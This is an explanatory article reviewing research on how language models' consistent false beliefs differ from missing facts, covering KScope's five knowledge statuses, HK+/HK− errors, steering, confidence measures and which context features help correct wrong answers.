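# Correcting false beliefs in language models: why a wrong fact needs different treatment from an unknown one

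## What is the difference between a false belief and a missing fact in a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. It also picks up facts, in the sense that it can complete "The capital of France is" without looking up the answer. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because the model answers from its parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The other source of answers is context, which is text in the prompt, such as a retrieved article.

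Most people call every wrong answer from a language model a hallucination, but these answers can come from either a missing fact or a false belief. Sometimes the model lacks the relevant information and guesses. At other times, training has left it with one definite but wrong answer. A single reply isn't enough to tell the two apart, since both look like a plain statement of fact, but a hundred replies to the same question are much more informative.

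### One question, many replies

Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on a mutated protein, KRAS G12C. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that sometimes gave G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation, when asked for the drug's target under identical instructions. Replies vary because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities.

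Suppose someone asks the model the question a hundred times, offering G12C, G12D and a third mutation, G12V, as choices. (The counts here are invented; only the switching between G12C and G12D comes from the example above.) The answers might split 34, 33 and 33, as they would with blind guessing. They might split 47, 46 and 7, with two answers about equally common and the third rare. Or the model might answer G12D 94 times and something else six times. These proportions are the model's answer distribution for the question. Someone who asked only once could have received "G12D" in all three cases.

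Real models show the first two patterns. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 every time, though the correct count is one. Its answers were split between two wrong values, but miscounting letters is closer to a calculation error than to a wrongly stored fact.

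Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define the third pattern strictly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They generate one reply by always picking the model's most probable next word and fifteen more by random sampling, and call an error self-consistent if all sixteen replies are wrong and mean the same thing. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models on trivia and science questions. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples fell sharply, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly and so made up a growing share of the remaining errors. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, and all nine are well behind today's frontier, so the trend may not hold for newer models.

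A false belief is a wrong answer that a model gives consistently, and a knowledge gap is a question on which it favours no answer or declines to give one. "Belief" here describes only the model's replies, without implying that the model experiences conviction or that anything inside it marks the answer as true. This restraint is sensible because, as Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, nobody can verify from outside whether a model knows a fact. A fact that never appears in its replies may be stored but unretrievable, or may never have been stored.

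### Five statuses from two questions

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, used these patterns to define five knowledge statuses. They start with the answer distribution, which gives a probability p₁, p₂, … for each possible answer when the prompt contains the question but no supporting text. They then identify the modes, a set of equally probable answers that are each more probable than any answer outside the set. The status depends on how many modes there are and whether the correct answer is among them.

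| Status | Answers that stand out | Is the right one among them? | Example (G12C, the right answer / G12D / G12V) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent correct | one | yes | 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 |
| Conflicting correct | more than one, fewer than all | yes | 0.47 / 0.47 / 0.06 |
| Absent | none, all are level | the question does not arise | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 |
| Conflicting wrong | more than one, fewer than all | no | 0.06 / 0.47 / 0.47 |
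| Consistent wrong | one | no | 0.03 / 0.94 / 0.03 |

The last row is the false belief, and the middle row is the missing fact. "Absent" also covers a model that mostly refuses to answer or mostly replies with something outside the list of options. Since the true probabilities are hidden, Xiao and colleagues estimate them from repeated replies to reworded versions of the question, and use a series of statistical tests to decide how many answers stand out.

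KScope classes a model as "consistent wrong" even if it gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 20% of the time. The same model would almost never qualify under the sixteen-reply rule of Tan and colleagues, because fifteen samples would all give the favoured answer only about once in two thousand tries. Their sampling setting favours the likeliest words, which would raise that figure, but not enough for the model to qualify reliably. A false belief in the KScope sense can therefore range from a mild lean to near certainty, and a correction that works on the mild ones could appear, on average, to work on false beliefs in general.

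The test questions are a second source of imprecision. Xiao and colleagues ran their experiments on questions with three options, and for two of the four question sets, another model, GPT-4o, wrote the wrong options. A model that doesn't know the answer may still tend to pick whichever option sounds most plausible. That would register as a consistent wrong answer, even though the same model's guesses might have varied if it had been given no options. The scheme itself also covers open questions, for which it first groups replies by meaning.

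### Why one uncertainty score is not enough

It is tempting to skip the five statuses and compress the distribution into a single number for how unsure the model is. The usual choice is entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability, and about 1.58 bits, the maximum for three options, when all three are equally likely. Xiao and colleagues give two distributions that entropy barely distinguishes. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 have an entropy of 1.369 bits, and probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 have an entropy of 1.371 bits. In the first distribution two answers are tied, which is a conflict. In the second, one answer is three times as likely as either of the others, which is a mild false belief if that answer is wrong.

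Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If the 0.60 were on the right answer instead of a wrong one, the entropy would be the same. A firm false belief, such as the 0.03 / 0.94 / 0.03 in the table, has an entropy of roughly 0.39 bits, the same as a well-known fact with those proportions. Farquhar and colleagues, who compute entropy over the meanings of replies, say their method catches arbitrary errors but doesn't help where a model is systematically wrong. Looking only at the most likely answer doesn't solve the problem either, because in a 0.45 / 0.45 / 0.10 split two answers are tied and the choice between them is random.

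### Is the right answer in there somewhere?

Unlike KScope, much of the research on wrong answers focuses on whether the right answer is somewhere in the model and can be elicited, and less on what the model answers instead.

Kim and colleagues call an error a "semantic illusion" if some rewording, instruction or sampling setting recovers the right answer without adding information. If none does, and the model never voices doubt, they call it a "confabulation", whether or not the wrong answer stays the same. By this test, the 60% false belief described above would be a semantic illusion if the right answer appeared in their trials, and the 94% one would quite possibly be a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues had earlier used "confabulation" for arbitrary errors, which they explicitly distinguished from consistent ones. Readers comparing results on "confabulation" across these papers need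 to check which definition each one uses.

A fact that a language model fails to give may still be stored in its weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply the missing name when given the source passage up to that point. It counts the fact as known only if the model can answer four questions about it, with two phrasings in each of two directions (who played at this club, and at which club did this band play). GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without writing out their reasoning first. Wikipedia is about the most favourable source for such a test, since developers are likely to favour it in training. Even so, the results suggest that when a strong model can't answer a question, the fact is more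 often encoded but not recalled than absent. Similarly, a model that consistently gives a wrong answer may still encode the right one. The study grades replies only as right or wrong, so its figures can't show how many of the failures were scattered guesses and how many were one repeated error.

There is evidence that the kind of failure affects what a correction can do. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated questions that a model got right on all six tries from questions that it never got right. They used altered prompts to induce errors on the first group, then put an instruction to be factual and precise in front of each prompt. The instruction repaired 9–51% of the induced errors, depending on the model and the altered prompt, compared with 1–3% of the errors on questions the model had never got right. The gap makes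 sense because an instruction adds no facts. But the second group includes both questions where the model guesses and questions where it repeats the same wrong answer, so the result doesn't separate missing facts from false beliefs.

Other work leaves the same gap. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) sorts questions into mastered, confused and missing, and describes "missing" as scattered guesses or high uncertainty, with an accuracy of 20% or less. A firm false belief would count as missing because its accuracy is near zero, even though the model's answers are neither scattered nor uncertain. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) studies wrong answers that models give with high certainty, but only where the same model had answered correctly under another prompt. It leaves to future work the cases where a model is certain of a wrong answer and has no better one. Relatively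 few of the many papers on hallucination therefore deal directly with false beliefs.

### Where the two come from, and where a correction can go

The origin of missing facts is fairly well understood. Kalai and colleagues show that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn, so the model must see each one often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Later training tends to hide these gaps, because most benchmarks give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know".

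It is less clear where false beliefs come from. Errors and common misconceptions in the training text are the most obvious possible sources. A belief can also become false when it goes out of date. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) has a separate error class for cases where the model still gives clinical guidance that a newer recommendation has replaced. Popular misconceptions can't explain every false belief, though. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B made the same self-consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. If both models had absorbed what many people wrongly write, one would expect more overlap, although the second model's much larger size may account for part of the difference.

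In-context correction adds text to the prompt without changing the weights, so it lasts only as long as that text is there. Model editing instead corrects the model by changing its weights or attaching a small module to them, so that it gives the new answer without supporting text.

A knowledge conflict occurs when the context and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a prompt stating that the capital of France is London. A text that corrects a false belief always creates such a conflict, because it contradicts the answer the model favours, but a text that supplies a missing fact has no favoured answer to contradict. Published counts of conflicts tend not to separate these cases clearly. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) reports that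 Llama2-7B was in conflict with the supplied document on 54% of a set of Google search questions. Xiao and colleagues object that this line of work usually treats a single reply as the model's knowledge, when it may be a guess.

If resolving a conflict between a model's belief and new information only takes more evidence, a false belief should yield to more of the same evidence that fills a gap, such as a clearer article or a second source. If not, the correction needs a different kind of evidence, as Xiao and colleagues cautiously suggest. Model editing raises a similar question about whether replacing an answer in the weights is harder than adding one where none stood out.

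## How can one tell which of the two a model has?

To correct a model's wrong answer, one first has to find out whether it is a firm belief or a guess. KScope, Xiao and colleagues' procedure for assigning the five statuses, needs only the model's replies and an answer key, so it works without access to the weights.

### Four tests on a hundred replies

KScope rewords the question 20 ways and collects 100 replies across them, because a model's answer can change with the phrasing. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues prompted the model to reason briefly, step by step, and then choose one of three numbered options. They settled on 20 rewordings and 100 replies by trying different values with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about cancer treatments. Beyond those numbers, the statuses mostly stopped changing.

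The replies then go through four statistical tests. Each test has a default assumption, such as "the model is guessing evenly", and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as lopsided as the real one. If that probability, called the p-value, is below 5%, the test rejects the assumption.

1. The first test looks for invalid replies, meaning refusals and answers that aren't among the options. If significantly more than half are invalid, the status is "absent". With 100 replies, that takes at least 59.
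2. The second test asks whether the valid replies could come from even guessing. If they could, the status is again "absent".
3. The third test looks for a conflict. It compares even guessing with three alternatives, in each of which two options tie for the lead and the remaining one trails. If none of them fits significantly better, the status is "absent". Otherwise the best-fitting pair goes forward.
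4. The fourth test compares the two options in that pair. If one is significantly ahead, the status is consistent, and otherwise it is conflicting. The answer key then decides between "correct" and "wrong".

In this example with invented counts, A is the right answer to all three questions and every reply is valid. On the first question, the model picks A 34 times, B 31 times and C 35 times. Guessing with equal probability would give a split at least this uneven nearly nine times in ten, so the procedure stops at the second test and returns "absent".

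On the next question, the counts for A, B and C are 46, 44 and 10. Guessing evenly among the three options would produce counts this uneven less than once in ten thousand tries. In the third test, only A and B can be the leading pair, because any pair that includes C has a lower average than the remaining option. The fourth test then compares 46 with 44. A fair coin tossed 90 times lands heads at least 46 times nearly half the time, so neither answer is significantly ahead, and the status is "conflicting correct".

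The last question has counts of 6 for A, 88 for B and 6 for C. Because A and C are tied, the third test could compare B with either one, and B wins by 88 to 6 both ways. The status is "consistent wrong", which means the model has a false belief.

Xiao and colleagues ran the procedure on nine Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with four sets of questions. The models had one consistent answer, right or wrong, more often than they had conflicting ones. When answers conflicted, the right one was usually among the leading answers.

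The statuses are less distinct than their names suggest. In theory, a conflict means that two answers are equally probable, but this is almost never exactly true of a real model, so in practice it means that the sample was too small to show which answer is more probable. A model with a 50% chance of answering B and a 40% chance of answering A would usually be classed as conflicting after 100 replies and as consistent after 1,000.

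The third test also gives odd results when one option leads and the other two are level, because none of its three patterns describes that case. Under the published rules, a split of 50/30/20 counts as consistent. A split of 50/25/25 fails the third test, with a p-value of about 0.07, and counts as absent, although half the replies agree and the second test has already ruled out uniform guessing. When the other two options are level, the leader needs about 55 of the 100 replies to pass. The rules will therefore class some mild false beliefs as missing facts.

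### Refusals, guesses and habits

The "absent" category covers both a model that declines to answer and one that makes up a different answer each time. Both lack the fact, but only the second will mislead a user.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) wrote 3,000 questions that a model has little or no means of answering and tested 14 models on them. The questions were about invented people and things, events after the model's training ended, very obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. The score combines how often a model declines to answer, how often it avoids making an unqualified false claim, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. Nearly all the models could find an answer when a document did contain it, so poor reading doesn't explain the differences. KScope's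 first test already counts refusals, and publishing that count next to the status would distinguish the two kinds of "absent".

The same test can hide a false belief or make one look firmer than it is. If a model repeatedly gives a wrong answer that isn't among the options, its replies count as invalid and the status is "absent", however consistent they are. But suppose that in 100 replies a model refuses 55 times, gives the wrong answer B 43 times, and gives A and C once each. Fifty-five refusals are too few to fail the first test, and the later tests ignore them, so the status is "consistent wrong" even though the model refused more often than it answered.

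Forcing a model to choose between three options can also make ignorance look like knowledge or a false belief. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question, but picks the first option 80% of the time when unsure. If the options always appear in the same order, about 80% of its replies will give the same answer. KScope will then classify the model as knowing the fact if the right answer comes first, and as holding a false belief if it doesn't. Rewording the question won't help, because the list of options stays the same. This is an inference from KScope's design, and Xiao and colleagues don't report how often it happens. In the cancer questions, which compare two treatments, they guarded against one form of it by varying which treatment came first.

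Calderon and colleagues shuffle the options between replies in their multiple-choice tests, which controls for habits tied to position. Each answer comes first equally often, so a habit of picking the first option spreads the replies evenly across the answers. Shuffling doesn't control for a preference for whichever option sounds most plausible. To check for that, one can ask the question again without any options and see whether the model gives the same wrong answer.

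The options do have one advantage, because a model that chooses B 88 times has also been shown the right answer. Calderon and colleagues found that models can often recognise an answer they fail to produce. When a question reversed the order in which the source text had presented a fact, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer facts, but with multiple choice the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones. A wrong answer chosen over the right one is therefore better evidence of a false belief than the same wrong answer to an open question, provided the options were shuffled. Consistently choosing the right answer is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because the model might not have produced that answer without the options.

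### Wrong answers from a model that has the right one

A model can also answer a question correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, the 2024 study by Simhi and colleagues, calls the wrong answer in such a case HK+, a hallucination despite knowledge. An error is HK− if the model lacks the knowledge. In the study, an instruction to be factual corrected some errors and had little effect on others.

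Simhi and colleagues distinguish the two using the six tries described earlier. For each try, they put three solved examples before the question and collect a short answer. The model always takes the most probable next word for one of the answers and uses mild random sampling for the other five. Errors on questions that the model never got right are HK−, and errors that an altered prompt induced on questions it had always got right are HK+. They leave out questions with mixed results.

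The altered prompts range from harmless to misleading. The mildest asks for factual, precise answers, and another is written in the chatty tone of an invented persona. A third, which contains deliberate typos, describes two students, Alice and Bob, and has Bob, the weaker student, answer a hard test that he only needs to pass. The most misleading prompt puts three questions with wrong answers before the real question.

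With these prompts, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters made errors on 4–24% of the questions they had known. The wrongly answered examples led to the most errors, at 11–24%, but errors on 4–12% followed even the request for accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful answers. The instruction may not explain all of these errors, because the three milder prompts included only one solved example where the original test had three, and that change alone could have caused some of them.

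An HK+ error is not a false belief, because the same model gives the right answer six times out of six under an ordinary prompt. KScope would most likely have classed it as "consistent correct". Simhi and colleagues recommend a better prompt or an intervention in the model's computation for HK+ errors, and an outside source or abstention for HK− errors.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested the distinction with such an intervention, called steering. While the model is answering, they add a fixed vector to its internal activity:

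E′ = E + α(F − H)

E is the activity at one point in the model, F is the average activity there over correct answers, H is the average over hallucinated ones, and α sets the strength of the steering. The added vector pushes the activity towards the pattern typical of correct answers. It isn't built from facts about the question, so a corrected answer should mean that the model already knew it. On a set of trivia questions, steering corrected 13–21% of HK+ errors and 5–7% of HK− errors.

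The gap supports the distinction, but only as an average over many questions. Steering corrected about one in five HK+ errors. It also corrected some HK− errors, so six failures out of six don't prove that the model lacks the fact.

*HACK* also tried prompts that human raters judged neutral, and these still produced errors on 4–11% of questions whose answers the model knew. Two models shared few of these errors, even on facts they both knew, so a list of HK+ errors from one model is of little use for diagnosing another.

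The paper then adds a second distinction, between answers that a model gives with high and with low certainty. That makes four kinds of error, with these names:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model has the right answer (HK+) | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the right answer (HK−) | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Most false beliefs belong under "uninformed guess", which covers both memorised wrong information and confident invention. The name fits the memorised kind poorly, because a model that learned an error from its training text isn't guessing. Simhi and colleagues define this class but limit their certainty experiments to the one above it in the table, so the evidence on confident errors comes mainly from questions that a model can answer correctly.

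### Why confidence doesn't settle it

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the February 2025 paper by Simhi and colleagues, had already examined those confident errors. It collects HK+ errors in the same way and selects those the model makes with high certainty. The altered prompts were a child's request for help with a school project and the story of Alice and Bob.

The paper measures certainty by the probability of the answer's first token (a word or part of a word), by the gap between that probability and that of the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy, which is how much the meaning varies across repeated replies. For each measure, it sets the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors had certainty above this threshold. *HACK* repeated the test with more natural prompts and found 9–43%. Since those prompts caused errors on 4–11% of the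 questions the model knew the answer to, confident errors probably affect fewer than 5% of such questions.

These errors don't look like random noise, because the same questions turn up under both prompts more often than chance would predict. For Mistral on trivia questions, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors. The models in both papers are small and date from 2024. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, made its errors with about as much certainty as the 9-billion-parameter model from the same family, but these results don't show what a current frontier model would do.

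Also, no single level of confidence works as a warning sign for every model. About 20% of the errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral, and at least 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions. Methods that make a model abstain when it is uncertain miss many of these confident errors. In *HACK*, classifiers that use the model's internal activity caught more of them, and training the classifiers on extra confident errors helped a little more.

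A model that wrongly answers "Arctic fox" with 95% probability may have learned the wrong animal, or it may correctly answer "polar bear" on another prompt. The probability doesn't distinguish these cases, but a differently framed prompt can show whether the model also gives the right answer. Low confidence doesn't prove a knowledge gap either, since many right answers in these experiments fell below the confidence threshold.

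A model's confidence carries some information. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) measured how uncertain 16 open models were about the first token of their answers. When a right answer and a wrong answer from the same model are picked at random, the right one has the lower uncertainty about 60–85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This helps in deciding which answers to check first, but it is far too weak to diagnose a single error. A model's stated confidence may not help much more. Şenol and colleagues found no reliable link between how well a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy and how readily it held back when it couldn't know the answer, although 14 models are too few to rule one out.

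### Is a missing fact really missing?

The label HK− is based on the assumption that a model which never gives the right answer doesn't know it. Work from 2026 makes this assumption hard to defend, at least for strong models.

Calderon and colleagues, who found that frontier models had encoded nearly all of the Wikipedia facts they were tested on, also let the models reason before answering. Models built for such reasoning then recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. None of these questions needs more than one step, so reasoning seems to help mainly by letting models recall facts they have already encoded.

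Obscure facts show the same gap between storage and recall. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages, but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. For the most-visited fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%.

Simhi and colleagues cut off each of the model's six answers after five tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning. KScope prompts the model to reason briefly first, so the same model could count as HK− in one study and as "consistent correct" in the other. Model size also matters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not encoded and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. A good part of HK− is probably missing knowledge in the models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that Simhi and colleagues tested, but one should not assume the same of a frontier model.

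Sok and colleagues looked for stored answers by giving models the first token of the right answer and letting them continue. When the right answer had at least two tokens, this cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, and a plausible but wrong one also lowered it in a check on Llama-3.1.

A corrected answer doesn't prove that the model had the fact, because the cue reveals part of the answer. If the question is which ocean contains the Java Trench and the cue is the first token, "Indian", the model needs to know very little else. Sok and colleagues accept this and call errors that a cue corrects "cue-recoverable", which leaves open whether the fact was stored. Two further results suggest that it often was. The models could answer most of the corrected questions without the cue when they reasoned first.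 They also continued a correct opening more confidently than a wrong opening of the same type to which they had assigned equal probability.

The cue worked more often when the model had already ranked the right answer highly. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors in which the right answer's first token had ranked second to fifth, and under a third of those in which it had ranked below the thousandth. Counting replies can miss this difference, because a model that gives the same wrong answer a hundred times may rank the right one second or far lower. The error might well be easier to correct in the first case.

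The cue can't serve as a correction, since whoever supplies it must already know the answer. When Sok and colleagues had the models search through possible first characters without the cue, accuracy improved little, because the models ranked their own wrong first character above the right one.

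## Which features of a context correct a false belief?

KScope can also show whether reading a text that contains the right answer changes the status of a model's replies. Xiao and colleagues used it to find out which properties of a text determine whether it corrects a wrong answer. Their experiment is the most direct evidence that correcting a false belief takes a different kind of text from filling a knowledge gap, though the evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract implies.

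### Texts that always contain the answer

Xiao and colleagues tested nine models from 2024: Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama-3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion, and Qwen-2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion. The questions came from four question sets, and every text contained evidence for the right answer.

| Question set | Questions | What the model had to decide | Text supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
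| Hemonc | 6,212 | whether one cancer treatment did better than another, worse, or no differently | abstracts of the medical papers |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | yes, no or maybe, on a medical research question | the paper's abstract |
| NQ | 3,596 | the answer to a Google search query | a Wikipedia page |
| HotpotQA | 6,119 | the answer to a question that combines several facts | the relevant sentences from Wikipedia |

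Each question received two statuses, one based on the model's replies without the text and one based on its replies with it. An update counted as successful only if the status with the text was "consistent correct". Suppose a model nearly always names Marie Curie as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics. Given a text about Wilhelm Röntgen, the real winner, it names each of them half the time. The false belief is much weaker, but the status is now "conflicting correct", so the update counts as a failure.

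The texts raised the share of consistent correct answers for every model and every question set, most of all on HotpotQA and least on Hemonc. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, although the texts narrowed the gap. With the texts, however, the smallest Qwen model gave more scattered answers to some PubMedQA questions, as did the Gemma models on some NQ questions. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the length of those texts was the cause.

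The Hemonc result shows one reason all of these numbers are hard to interpret. To answer a Hemonc question, the model has to work out from an abstract whether one treatment really beat the other. If it still answers wrongly, it may have kept its false belief or misread the abstract, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Questions hard enough to produce a false belief may well also come with texts that are hard to read.

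### Eleven features

Xiao and colleagues measured eleven features in three groups.

- **Difficulty** covers the length of the text, its readability (from the number of words per sentence and syllables per word) and the number of different words in it.
- **Relevance** covers how close the text is to the question in meaning, according to a separate model, and three measures of the word pairs they share.
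- **Familiarity** covers the perplexity and the entropy of the question, and the same two measures for the text.

ROUGE-2 recall, precision and F1 measure how many pairs of neighbouring words two texts share. The question "Who received the first Nobel Prize in physics?" has seven such pairs. The sentence "Wilhelm Röntgen received the first Nobel Prize in physics in 1901" has ten, six of which also occur in the question. Recall is therefore 6/7, or 0.86, and precision is 6/10, or 0.60. F1, which combines the two, is 0.71. A whole Wikipedia page might have the same recall, but its precision would be close to zero because it contains thousands of other pairs.

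Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the words of a text. If the model gave each word a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. The entropy of a text usually measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next words, rather than over final answers, so it is high where many continuations seem plausible.

The eleven features overlap a good deal. F1 is calculated from recall and precision, precision falls as the context gets longer, and a longer context nearly always has more distinct words. The question's perplexity and entropy aren't properties of the context, so rewriting the context can't change them.

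### How the features became a ranking

Xiao and colleagues then fitted a separate logistic regression for each combination of model, question set and starting status. Nine models, four sets and five statuses make up to 180 regressions, or 36 for each status. Each regression predicts the probability P that the text leaves the model consistently correct:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁

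The x's are the eleven features, put on a common scale, and the b's are the weights the regression learns for them. Many combinations had too few successes or too few failures to analyse. For example, when Gemma-9B was already consistently correct on a HotpotQA question, it stayed correct almost 99% of the time, which leaves hardly any failures to explain. The analysis dropped combinations with fewer than 50 questions, fewer than ten successes or fewer than ten failures. It also dropped regressions that did no better than always predicting the more common outcome, which is a low bar because that rule never identifies the rarer outcome.

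Xiao and colleagues used SHAP values to compare features within a regression. A SHAP value is the amount by which one feature moves the prediction for one question away from the average prediction. In a regression like this one, it is essentially the feature's weight multiplied by how far the feature is from its average. A feature's importance is the average size of its SHAP values, ignoring sign. For each status, they counted how often each feature was among the five most important and ranked the features by that frequency.

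The ranking ignores the sign of each feature's effect, so length could rank first for two statuses even if short texts help in one and long texts help in the other. Xiao and colleagues evidently took shorter to be better when they later rewrote the texts, but the ranking shows only that length made a difference.

### A weak correlation over eleven ranks

Context length and entropy ranked high for every status. The rankings for "absent" and "conflicting correct" both resembled the one for "consistent correct", and the rankings for the two conflicting statuses resembled each other. The ranking for "consistent wrong" had relatively low correlations with the rest, and its frequencies were flatter, so no feature stood out as clearly. Xiao and colleagues conclude that overcoming a firm false belief "may require different context features". In the abstract of the published version, they make the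 stronger claim that preferences "diverge sharply" when the model is consistently wrong.

If this is right, a text that fills a gap has much in common with one that leaves a correct answer undisturbed, and a text that corrects a false belief is a different matter. But the comparison between statuses depends on Spearman's rank correlation, which for eleven features is

ρ = 1 − (d₁² + d₂² + … + d₁₁²) / 220

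where each d is the difference between a feature's ranks in the two lists. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. Five statuses make ten pairs, so Xiao and colleagues divided the usual 5% threshold by ten and required a p-value below 0.005. With eleven ranks, this takes a correlation of about 0.78.

A correlation can easily fall below 0.78 because of a single feature. Suppose two rankings are identical except that the first feature in one is eighth in the other, so that the seven features it passes each move up by one. The squared differences add up to 49 + 7 = 56, and the correlation is 0.75. The rankings would fail the test even though the other ten features are in the same order. Overlap between the features makes such a jump more likely, because a regression can give most of the weight to length in one case and to the number of different words in another, with little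 change in its predictions.

A weak correlation computed from only eleven ranks is also imprecise. An observed value of 0.4 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. Some pairs that don't involve false beliefs also failed the threshold. Xiao and colleagues name three pairs that passed, which leaves seven, and three of those don't include "consistent wrong".

The flat ranking for false beliefs has two possible explanations. Xiao and colleagues take it to mean that none of these features has much effect on a model with a firm wrong answer. The regressions for that status could also be noisier than the others. The top five features in a noisy regression are more or less random, so a ranking built from many such regressions will be flat and correlate weakly with the other rankings, even if the same features matter for every status.

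Chance also contributes to the high frequencies. A feature picked at random would be in the top five 5/11 of the time, or 45%, and the paper's chart of important features starts at 50%. Even with all 36 regressions available, an irrelevant feature would reach 50% about a third of the time. The result for length and entropy is more reliable, because the same irrelevant feature would be unlikely to rank high in all five statuses by chance.

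### Rewriting the texts

Xiao and colleagues followed the rankings with an experiment, which is better evidence because they changed the texts and observed the results. They tested four treatments of the texts on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o and compared the success rates with those of the original texts.

1. In naïve summarisation, GPT-4o received the text with a bare request to summarise it.
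2. Constrained summarisation asked GPT-4o for a shorter text that preserved every fact, stayed fluent and kept all the main words of the question.
3. The credibility treatment left the text as it was and put a description of its source in front of it.
4. The combined treatment put the description of the source in front of the constrained summary.

Naïve summaries lowered the success rate throughout. Constrained summaries raised it for every starting status except "consistent wrong", where the model holds a false belief. Credibility information was more effective for that status, and combining it with a constrained summary was better still, while keeping the summary's benefits for the other four statuses. Averaged over the statuses and the three models, the combination raised the success rate by 4.3 percentage points.

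The 4.3 points are an average that includes questions the model already answered correctly, where success means only that the text did no harm, so they don't measure how well the treatment corrects false beliefs. The written results give the direction of the effect for each status, but the only size they give is this average.

The constrained summaries may have done better than the naïve ones for reasons other than the eleven features. Only the constrained prompt required keeping every fact, so the naïve summaries may have done worse because they left out the evidence. Both kinds of summary also raised the perplexity and entropy of the text in the Hemonc set, although the constrained prompt was meant to keep them steady. The constrained summaries still worked, and the rise in entropy may have helped, since entropy was one of the two features that mattered for every status.

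For false beliefs, the constrained summary didn't help on its own, but it did help when the credibility information was there too. Perhaps clearer text helps a model only when the context also indicates that the text is credible. Xiao and colleagues don't test this idea, and the small difference between averages could also be due to chance.

### Was it the source or the instruction?

The credibility treatment gives the most useful result for anyone who wants to correct a false belief, but it has a serious confound. The added passage gave the title, journal and publication date of each paper for the medical questions, and the title of the Wikipedia page for the others. It also described the sources as credible and told the model to prioritise the context over its internal memory because the context was factual and up to date.

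A model that then changes its answer may be responding to the journal, the praise of the source or the instruction. Xiao and colleagues didn't test these separately. The titles may also have added evidence, since a medical paper's title sometimes states its finding and a Wikipedia page's title can be the answer to the question. None of the eleven features describes a text's source, so the rankings couldn't have predicted that credibility would help. They suggested that false beliefs were different in some way, and credibility was a separate guess about what the difference might be.

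The original texts also came with an instruction, but a milder one that asked the model to choose an answer "based on the context". The experiment therefore compares a mild instruction with a stronger one plus a source. Separating the effect of the source from that of the stronger instruction would require a version with the source and the mild instruction, and another with the strong instruction and no source.

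Newer research has tested the two parts separately, but not on false beliefs. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) kept a false claim fixed and changed only how the prompt presented it. One prompt said that the grass is "definitely purple", and another called this an unverified rumour. Without any instruction to prefer the context, Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim 14% of the time when it was presented as a rumour and 90% when it was presented as definite. The researchers then took matching prompts and swapped the part of the model's internal activity that tracks authority, which reproduced 68% of the shift in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. Authoritative wording therefore has an effect of its own, and part of its mechanism can be seen inside the model.

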